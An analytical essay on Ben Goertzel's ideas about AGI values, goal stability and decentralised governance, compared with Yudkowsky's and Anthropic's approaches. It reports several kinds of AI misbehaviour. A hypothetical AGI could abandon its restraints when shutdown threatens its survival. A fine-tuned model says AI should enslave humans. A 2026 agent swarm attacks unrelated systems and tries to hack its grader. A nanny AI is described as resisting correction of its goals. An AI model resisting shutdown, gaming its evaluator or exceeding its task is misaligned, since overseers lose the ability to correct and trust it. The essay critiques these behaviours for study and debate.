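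In 2026 he still thought in terms of upbringing. When Shapira asked whether it was hard to make an AI care about people, Goertzel compared it to raising a child to be warm and compassionate, which he said was "not that hard", and offered his three adult children as evidence. Shapira objected that much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said that an AGI would likewise need the right design and initial goals before anyone began to raise it. That is a large concession, because parents don't have to design a child's capacity to love, and good parenting can't create that capacity in an animal born without it.

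### Compared with which humans?

The Value Evolution Thesis concerns what happens after the AGI's upbringing. Goertzel imagines people upgrading their brains carefully, in open discussion with others, and keeping only changes that seem good by their own values. Over many rounds, this would lead to a range of possible future minds, some much more likely than others. According to the thesis, if an AGI with roughly the same values improved itself with similar care, its range of possible futures, and how likely each was, would closely resemble theirs.

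Goertzel compares the AGI with humans who have transformed themselves, and he expects both to end up with values radically different from ours. Each version would find the next one acceptable, but small changes add up, and distant descendants might seem bizarre or outrageous to their ancestors. He points out that modern people have probably dropped many values that cavemen thought essential. He calls this gradual change "an unusual kind of 'human-friendliness'" and thinks it is the only kind we can sensibly ask for.

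The AGI also has to accept substrate independence, the idea that a mind depends on its patterns and not on what it is made of. Otherwise it might not think of itself as the same sort of being as a human. If the idea is false, Goertzel says, the thesis probably fails, because the differences between brains and computers would lead humans and AGIs to make different changes. Chaos could also undermine the thesis, since tiny differences between a human and an AGI could grow until their descendants had nothing in common. He replies that chaos would make the descendants of different humans diverge just as widely, so the range of outcomes could still be the same for humans and AGIs. The thesis would then survive but be much less reassuring, because the forecast for both would be that "anything might happen".

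The comparison also hides a difference in who checks the changes. People give their close peers the power to undo any change that goes badly against their shared values, while the AGI studies its own changes and sets up its own way of undoing them. If one of those changes damages the AGI's judgement, it may not recognise that the change should be undone.

Even if the thesis is true, enhanced humans might be kind to people who stay as they are or might push them aside, and an AGI that resembled the enhanced humans would do the same. Goertzel suspects that nearly all superintelligences will eventually converge on some abstract form of joy, growth and choice, but warns that this could include many value systems we would find abhorrent.

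### Whose wishes should count?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new aim for a friendly AI, which was to act on what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, wherever those wishes agree. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a calmer Fred would be horrified, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

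In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel retold the story with a man named Fred, who wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother. A wiser Fred would be disgusted. Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of any being that worked out what he really wanted in this way and then imposed it on him. Finding out about Susie for himself is part of being Fred, and a superintelligence that imposed the conclusion on him would take that away.

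Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), uses the goals and beliefs that people have now. A computer would search for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to what people hold, and well supported by evidence. It wouldn't have to predict future versions of people, and the result would change as humanity changed. Goertzel thought that a simple version could be built with the AI tools of 2010. He also had a technical reason to distrust extrapolation. When his own reasoning software repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original ones, even though a consistent set existed close to them.

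CAV respects people as they are, so Goertzel concedes that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. In 2004 he had objected to basing an AGI on what most people wish they were, because most people believe in God, which he considers a harmful delusion, and most people once accepted slavery. The evidence test might remove some false beliefs, but it can't remove a cruel goal, because evidence can't refute a goal. CAV's designers would also have to decide how to average people's views and how much weight to give each test. Goertzel regarded this freedom as a feature, and suspected that CEV would allow just as much if anyone specified it in detail. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he recast the idea in 2012 as a creative blend of different values because readers had mistaken aggregating for averaging.

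Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for values to change. He wrote that we may look like barbarians to people a few years from now, and he rejected every plan to give an AI a short list of commandments. He meant CEV only as a starting procedure, which could rewrite itself, replace itself with something else or shut down if humanity would want that. Where people's future choices were unpredictable, it was meant to leave the options open.

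The word "imposed" is a fairer criticism. The programmers choose the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky admitted that their choice could greatly affect the whole species. The AI would also act on a prediction of what people would agree to, without waiting for them to agree. He tried to limit the damage by making the AI much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. But a person it overruled would still have only the AI's claim that a wiser version of them approved.

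### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel's picture of a healthy mind draws heavily on the work of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who developed the idea of open-ended intelligence. They describe a mind as a self-organising system with two drives that sometimes help each other and sometimes conflict. These are individuation, which means keeping its boundaries and continuing to exist, and self-transcendence, which means growing into forms its earlier self could not have understood.

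Goertzel told Shapira that the alternative would be to fix the 2026 values of "some particular slice of human society" in an enormously powerful system. He expected this to fail in bizarre ways and doubted it was possible anyway, because somebody would connect the system to something that did grow. The moral part of his objection is strong, since a machine given the values of 1800 might still be defending slavery.

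Open-ended intelligence describes how minds change, not whether they change for the better. An empire also maintains itself while outgrowing its old borders, and its expansion may harm its neighbors. Goertzel needs some way to keep an AGI's values from going wrong as they develop, and in 2024 he tried to provide one using mathematics.

### Can mathematics keep goals steady?

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving an AGI a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. The metagoal can aim at goal stability, where the main goals hardly change, or at moderated goal evolution, where they may change by any amount over time but never too fast. He rejects the obvious solution of making part of the AI unchangeable, because an AGI could adapt its other parts to get around the fixed one, or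 persuade or bribe somebody to change it.

To achieve stability, the AGI has to make each change in its goals smaller than the last by at least a fixed ratio. Goertzel connects this with the contraction mapping theorem. In that theorem, if a rule always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed ratio, repeating the rule leads from every starting point to the same fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged.

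Suppose a hypothetical AGI has only one value, respect for a human's refusal, scored from 0 to 100. At each revision, it halves the score and adds 10. If the score starts at 100, it goes to 60, 40, 30 and 25, approaching 20. If it starts at 0, it goes to 10, 15 and 17.5, also approaching 20. Each revision halves the distance to 20, and a score of 20 stays the same.

The AGI in this example becomes stable, but it ends up caring very little whether people say no. It started at 100 and lost four-fifths of its respect for refusals, although each change was smaller than the one before. An AGI that halved its score and added 45 at each step would settle at 90. The theorem applies to both, so it can show that the goals will settle, but not that they will be good.

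The argument also has a gap, because the metagoal only requires an AGI's own changes to shrink. A kind AGI and a cruel one could both meet that requirement and settle in different places. They would reach the same end point only if each revision brought them closer to each other. Goertzel argues that on average it would, but that doesn't follow from the metagoal. If it did, kind and cruel AGIs would end up alike and their starting points would hardly matter, which he doesn't believe. He told Shapira to picture a basin, a region of starting points that lead to the same place, and to build the AGI well inside the compassionate one. The argument could work inside such a basin, but someone would have to know where its edges were.

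Goertzel describes the paper as "semi-formal", with sketches instead of full proofs, and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might be too weak, or a rare disaster might undo years of steady progress. The AGI might also measure changes in its goals badly, so that it looked stable while its goals drifted. Even if everything works, he expects random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly.

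Moderated goal evolution fits his philosophy better, but its guarantee is weaker because it stabilizes only the pace of change. If the hypothetical AGI could move by at most one point a day, it could still go from 100 to 0 in a hundred days, though people would have some warning. One version of this metagoal relies on Schauder's theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but gives no simple method for finding it. The AGI would have to search among possible changes to itself, which takes a lot of computing power or intelligence. Goertzel sees a benefit in this, because an AGI that has to predict its own behaviour has a reason to remain understandable to itself.

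He expects real systems to mix the two approaches. In the mixture he suggests, the AGI could set both metagoals aside and try "more adventurous self-modification" if neither seemed compatible with its survival or growth. This exception is worrying because people trying to switch the AGI off would presumably threaten its survival, so it could abandon these restraints just when people had decided that something was wrong.

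In 2026 he acknowledged the limits of the mathematics. His argument that a compassionate superintelligence would stay compassionate depends partly on its ability to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He told Shapira that he couldn't show the same for a system barely at human level, and the mathematics doesn't help if an AGI starts out with bad values. He considers the period between the first AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, but his best results apply only after it. For the early stages, he relies on experiments instead.

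### What language models have shown

In his 2025 review, Goertzel writes that the ability to influence the behaviour of today's language models through training "hints that value learning is tractable". It is harder to establish whether training teaches the values that the trainers had in mind.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained no opinions about humanity, but afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who had asked about something else. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The model had apparently learned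 something about the sort of character who writes bad code for an unsuspecting user.

Goertzel could cite part of this as support. It fits his view that values are spread throughout a mind, and a team at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the damage. But the original result is poor evidence that value learning is under control, since the model learned something other than what its trainers taught.

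None of this tests the Value Learning Thesis directly, because nobody raised these models through years of interaction with people. It does suggest that people can teach an AI consistently and with good intentions and still not know what it has learned.

### Who can say stop?

The main reason for keeping humans in charge for now is that AI models may be mistaken or have flawed values, possibly without knowing it. Anthropic gives this reason in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, even ahead of its other ethical values. By safety it means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

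People who can correct a model will sometimes stop it from doing good if its values are good, but their correction may be the only thing that prevents a disaster if its values are bad. As long as nobody can reliably tell which is the case, it seems better for the model to accept correction. This argument assumes that the overseers are decent, and Goertzel has reason to question that, since he worries about companies and governments using early AGI for their own ends.

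Goertzel's objection to fixing an AI's values as those of 2026 has less force against Anthropic's approach. Anthropic ties the priority on oversight to the present phase, and people who can correct an AI can also update its values when their own improve. Goertzel doubts that any fixed restraint would hold an AGI above human level. He may be right, but that is a reason to get the values right while correction still works. In his Value Evolution Thesis, careful humans let their peers undo changes that go wrong, and he could ask the same of an AGI.

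## How does he propose to build and govern beneficial AGI?

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente, wanted AGI systems to consult people while rewriting themselves, and to correct one another when one went wrong. They wrote the paper with OpenCog in mind. They didn't think anybody could guarantee that an AGI would be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for acting with human benefit in mind, so they looked for ways to make it more likely.

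### Nine ways to improve the odds

Two of the nine concern design. Goertzel and Pitt say an AGI needs the capacity for every kind of ethical understanding that people have, and they match these kinds to types of memory. For instance, memory of past events lets it judge a new case by similar old ones, and memory of skills lets it form good habits that it can't put into words. They say it also needs a stable hierarchy of goals, with a few at the top and the rest derived from them. Here they deliberately depart from the human model, because people often abuse great power when they have no oversight. They concede that writing a goal down doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it. They also had not yet chosen goals that promoted friendliness, and their game characters sought things like energy, certainty and company.

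The third way is moral education suited to the AGI's stage of development. Its teachers should teach it to share before they teach it about justice, and they should follow their own principles where it can see them. The plan was for human players to teach OpenCog characters in a game world. The characters' goal system would be "initially biased to seek approval from the teacher". Children start out in much the same way, but an AI that never outgrew seeking approval would be the hardest case for the Value Learning Thesis.

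Three more concern the AGI's social setting. Developers should connect it closely to the "Global Brain", meaning people, computers and the internet considered as one system, so that many people can give it ethical feedback at once. People who disagree should also work out shared values for it to follow. Goertzel and Pitt based this on a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. They hoped people could use it to reach a "coherent blended volition", doing the work that Yudkowsky had assigned to software. Finally, a community of AGIs with similar ethics should monitor and restrain each other. Goertzel and Pitt admit that this won't help if one member has a hard takeoff and leaves the others behind. It also won't help if all the members have the same fault, which is quite likely if they are copies of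 one design.

The remaining proposals concern timing. Early self-improvement should be fairly slow, with a lot of human involvement, and the theory of AGI ethics should advance along with the software. Yet people should build advanced AGI soon, before there is enough computing infrastructure for developers who care little about ethics to build it by brute force. This is in tension with the advice to go slowly, and the deadline may already have passed. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that trillion-dollar companies were now focusing on AGI.

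### Openness and the AI Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open-source development, though they called this an intuition. Outsiders can find mistakes in public code, and secrecy is unreliable because a member of an elite group can defect or someone can take the project by force. They knew that terrorists might copy an open project, but took some comfort in how little use terrorists make of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because the people who join such groups can rarely turn it into working technology.

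Around the same time, Goertzel was considering an almost opposite plan. In the manifesto, he had argued that in an uncoordinated world, where many developers have military aims, there is a strong case for moving quickly towards beneficial technology, and he presented the "AI babysitter" as an extreme form of that case. Goertzel (2011) took the idea seriously in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, where he imagined an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of huge numbers of robots. It would help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, quickly making itself smarter, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over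 control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, and that humans will be less and less able to keep watch. He thought a limited AI guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He concluded that using such a guardian as a temporary nanny was probably a good idea, although he wrote that "a large part of my personality rebels" against it. If he is right that doing damage takes less and less skill, terrorists' lack of skill won't protect anyone for long, and a capable open-source AI could supply the skill they lack.

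The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs will have given up trying to bring one about. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) offered the AI nanny as one way this could happen, and included a version that would prevent superintelligence forever.

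Other people thought Goertzel had underestimated how hard a nanny AI would be to build. Althaus (2011) shared the essay on LessWrong in *LINK*, where Vladimir Nesov commented that a nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because its builders would face the same dangers and also want it to carry out one specific wish. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel found this kind of objection implausible, because a nanny wouldn't have to keep its goals while radically modifying itself.

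That removes one hard problem, but the builders would have to get the goals right the first time, because a machine that resists changing its goals will also resist having people correct them. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution, and suggested making the nanny open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals. He has since argued that an AGI would find ways around any part of itself that its makers tried to fix in place, which further weakens the case for the nanny. He did not include the nanny when he listed the realistic options for Shapira in 2026.

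### Hyperon and OmegaClaw

Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, is an open-source framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning about uncertain facts and with programs that evolve through variation and selection. It stores knowledge in a symbolic network called the AtomSpace. Goertzel's team designed its programming language, MeTTa, for programs that rewrite themselves. Goertzel told Shapira that the team had spent three years making the infrastructure work at scale and was now moving prototypes built over a couple of decades onto it.

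Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) before putting it into use. Goertzel doesn't think this approach will lead to AGI. A brain keeps learning while it thinks, but a neural network that keeps training tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He also says language models are bad at connecting their reasoning to reality, remember events poorly, and only recombine what people have fed into them. He would still use one inside an AGI as an "amazing knowledge oracle", with another system at the centre setting goals and making decisions. He blames many of these limitations on backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights, so his team is working on an alternative called predictive coding, which he hopes will let the weights change while the system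 is in use.

OmegaClaw is the first practical product of this work to surprise Goertzel. It began with OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that the model can act online. Goertzel liked the idea but thought the code was a mess. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, rebuilt it in a few hundred lines of MeTTa and gave it a lasting symbolic memory. If a user suggests that an OmegaClaw agent improve its own memory or reasoning, the agent will rewrite its code during the conversation. Goertzel said he got far more capability out of the system than he thought he had put in, though he admitted that this impression was subjective and might not show up on benchmarks.

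Sometimes an agent rewrites its own code so badly that it stops working. Others try to do what they think the user wants and get it completely wrong. The agents used to test changes directly on themselves, but now each one tests them on a clone of itself.

This is a sensible precaution, and the sort of lesson Goertzel hopes to learn from weak systems. It works best for faults that show up quickly, like a crash. A clone that has become more capable but slightly less responsive to what its user wants might pass unless somebody knows how to test for that. Goertzel said he had not yet begun giving up capability for better alignment. He expected to add a goal system with compassion near the top by the end of the summer of 2026. That autumn, he planned to study agents that become more capable but start pursuing their own aims. We would learn much more from those experiments than from the failures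 he described, which were mostly obvious. He also found that agents cut off from the internet were much less interesting, so studying them offline, the safest method, may also be the least informative.

### Who would own it?

SingularityNET launched in 2017 with its own cryptocurrency token. It aims to let AGI run on computers around the world without a central owner. In 2024 it merged its token with those of two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the ASI Alliance. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025. SingularityNET also started a series of Beneficial General Intelligence conferences, beginning in Panama in 2024.

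By 2026 Goertzel had decided that the work needed more computing power and more people, so he was launching OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence). It will have a for-profit company and a non-profit organisation, each with its own money and staff, which he says is the structure OpenAI should have had. He is trying to write agreements that stop the company from overpowering the non-profit once AGI arrives. He doesn't expect to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to compete as the Linux operating system did, with a large community of volunteer developers, and to use idle processors in people's phones and laptops.

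This arrangement creates commercial interests of its own. Goertzel imagines a professional paying $500 a month for an AGI assistant, which the system would convert into ASI tokens behind the scenes. These tokens were worth about $541 million in total at the time of the interview, and SingularityNET pays developers from a reserve of them. More use would therefore tend to raise the value of the tokens that pay for the research. If somebody discovered a dangerous fault and wanted to switch the service off for six months, everyone holding tokens would have a financial reason to object, even though no single company would own the AGI.

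### The case for decentralisation

Goertzel considers the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. He fears an arms race during it in which an American AI and a Chinese one each have to rewrite themselves faster than the other. A rational, democratic world government might handle this well, but he sees no chance of one in the next few years. He told Shapira that this leaves either a mixture of groups in every country having their own AGI, which he prefers, or Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling a big one.

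But Trump, Xi and Putin can download the published code too, and run it on far more computers than a network of volunteers can. Openness would help only if the smaller groups could together outmatch a government, or if wide access helped defenders more than attackers. Goertzel hopes for both, but hasn't shown that either is likely.

He argued in his 2025 review that an AGI shaped by a great many people is less likely to end up with a narrow goal, such as serving one company's interests. This is plausible for goals that people choose deliberately. Broad participation does less to prevent goals that nobody chose or noticed, which MIRI worries about most.

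Goertzel expects the AIs to form a mindplex after superintelligence arrives. They could exchange parts of their minds directly, so they would understand each other far better than humans understand one another. He says there is a strong mathematical argument that agents solve more hard problems by sharing ideas than by hiding them and competing.

Even if that's true, cooperation only benefits outsiders if the group cares about them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents cooperated very well, sacrificing themselves for the success of the group, but attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. Goertzel accepts that a mindplex could be malevolent, and when Shapira pressed him, he said he was relying on the individual minds to care about humans and other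 sentient beings. Decentralisation may help such minds correct each other's mistakes, but it gives people little protection if the minds don't care about them.

### Should the leading companies slow down?

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. He proposes that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do even if the others didn't. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want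 to halt training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Two days after the essay came out, Goertzel (2026) agreed in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that there are real risks and that developers are not taking enough care, but he thought sincere worry had become mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He traces this to human nature. Evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded motives, civilisation made the two harder to reconcile, and people hide the conflict by telling themselves flattering stories. He thinks evil comes from losing the balance between preserving oneself and outgrowing oneself, which can happen to anyone. He says he has more than once succumbed to the grandiosity and self-protection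 involved. He therefore considers it less important to choose the right people to control AGI than to understand what pushes people, companies and countries out of balance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't want Amodei to set the pace.

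Amodei's interests are a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, but they don't show that full speed is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

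Goertzel is also competing to build AGI. Shapira asked him whether he would turn up a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research. He said he would, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. This makes his support for acceleration depend on a forecast that he will win. It also fits poorly with the 2012 paper, in which Goertzel and Pitt wanted slow early self-improvement and a theory of ethics that kept up with the software, which is close to what Amodei is asking for.

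### What if language models get there first?

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the many tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Goertzel leads the society, so it has no obvious reason to favor a rival approach.

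Astra did extremely well on some benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Within days, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said Astra had formalised and verified the proof.

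The AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. None of these scores shows that a model can keep learning for years without forgetting, the ability Goertzel most wants. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 supports his view that memory matters, but OpenAI got that improvement by adding something to a language model, without replacing backpropagation or using anything like Hyperon. The Navier–Stokes proof is also hard to reconcile with his claim that these models only recombine what people have fed into them.

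Goertzel could reply that a language model with added memory and a proof checker is already the kind of hybrid he has recommended for years. He may be right, but that would do little for his plan for governing AGI if a few companies built the hybrid first, because the plan depends heavily on his own side building it. A decentralised network can't take a finished AGI away from the company that owns it. If the company released the weights, SingularityNET could spread the system around the world, but other people would already have designed and raised it.

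Some of his programme would still be useful. A company could test changes on clones of its AI, involve people in each round of self-improvement and ask a wide range of the public what the AI should value. But Goertzel couldn't make it do so without outside evaluators and legal limits, enforced by governments he doesn't trust to manage the transition.
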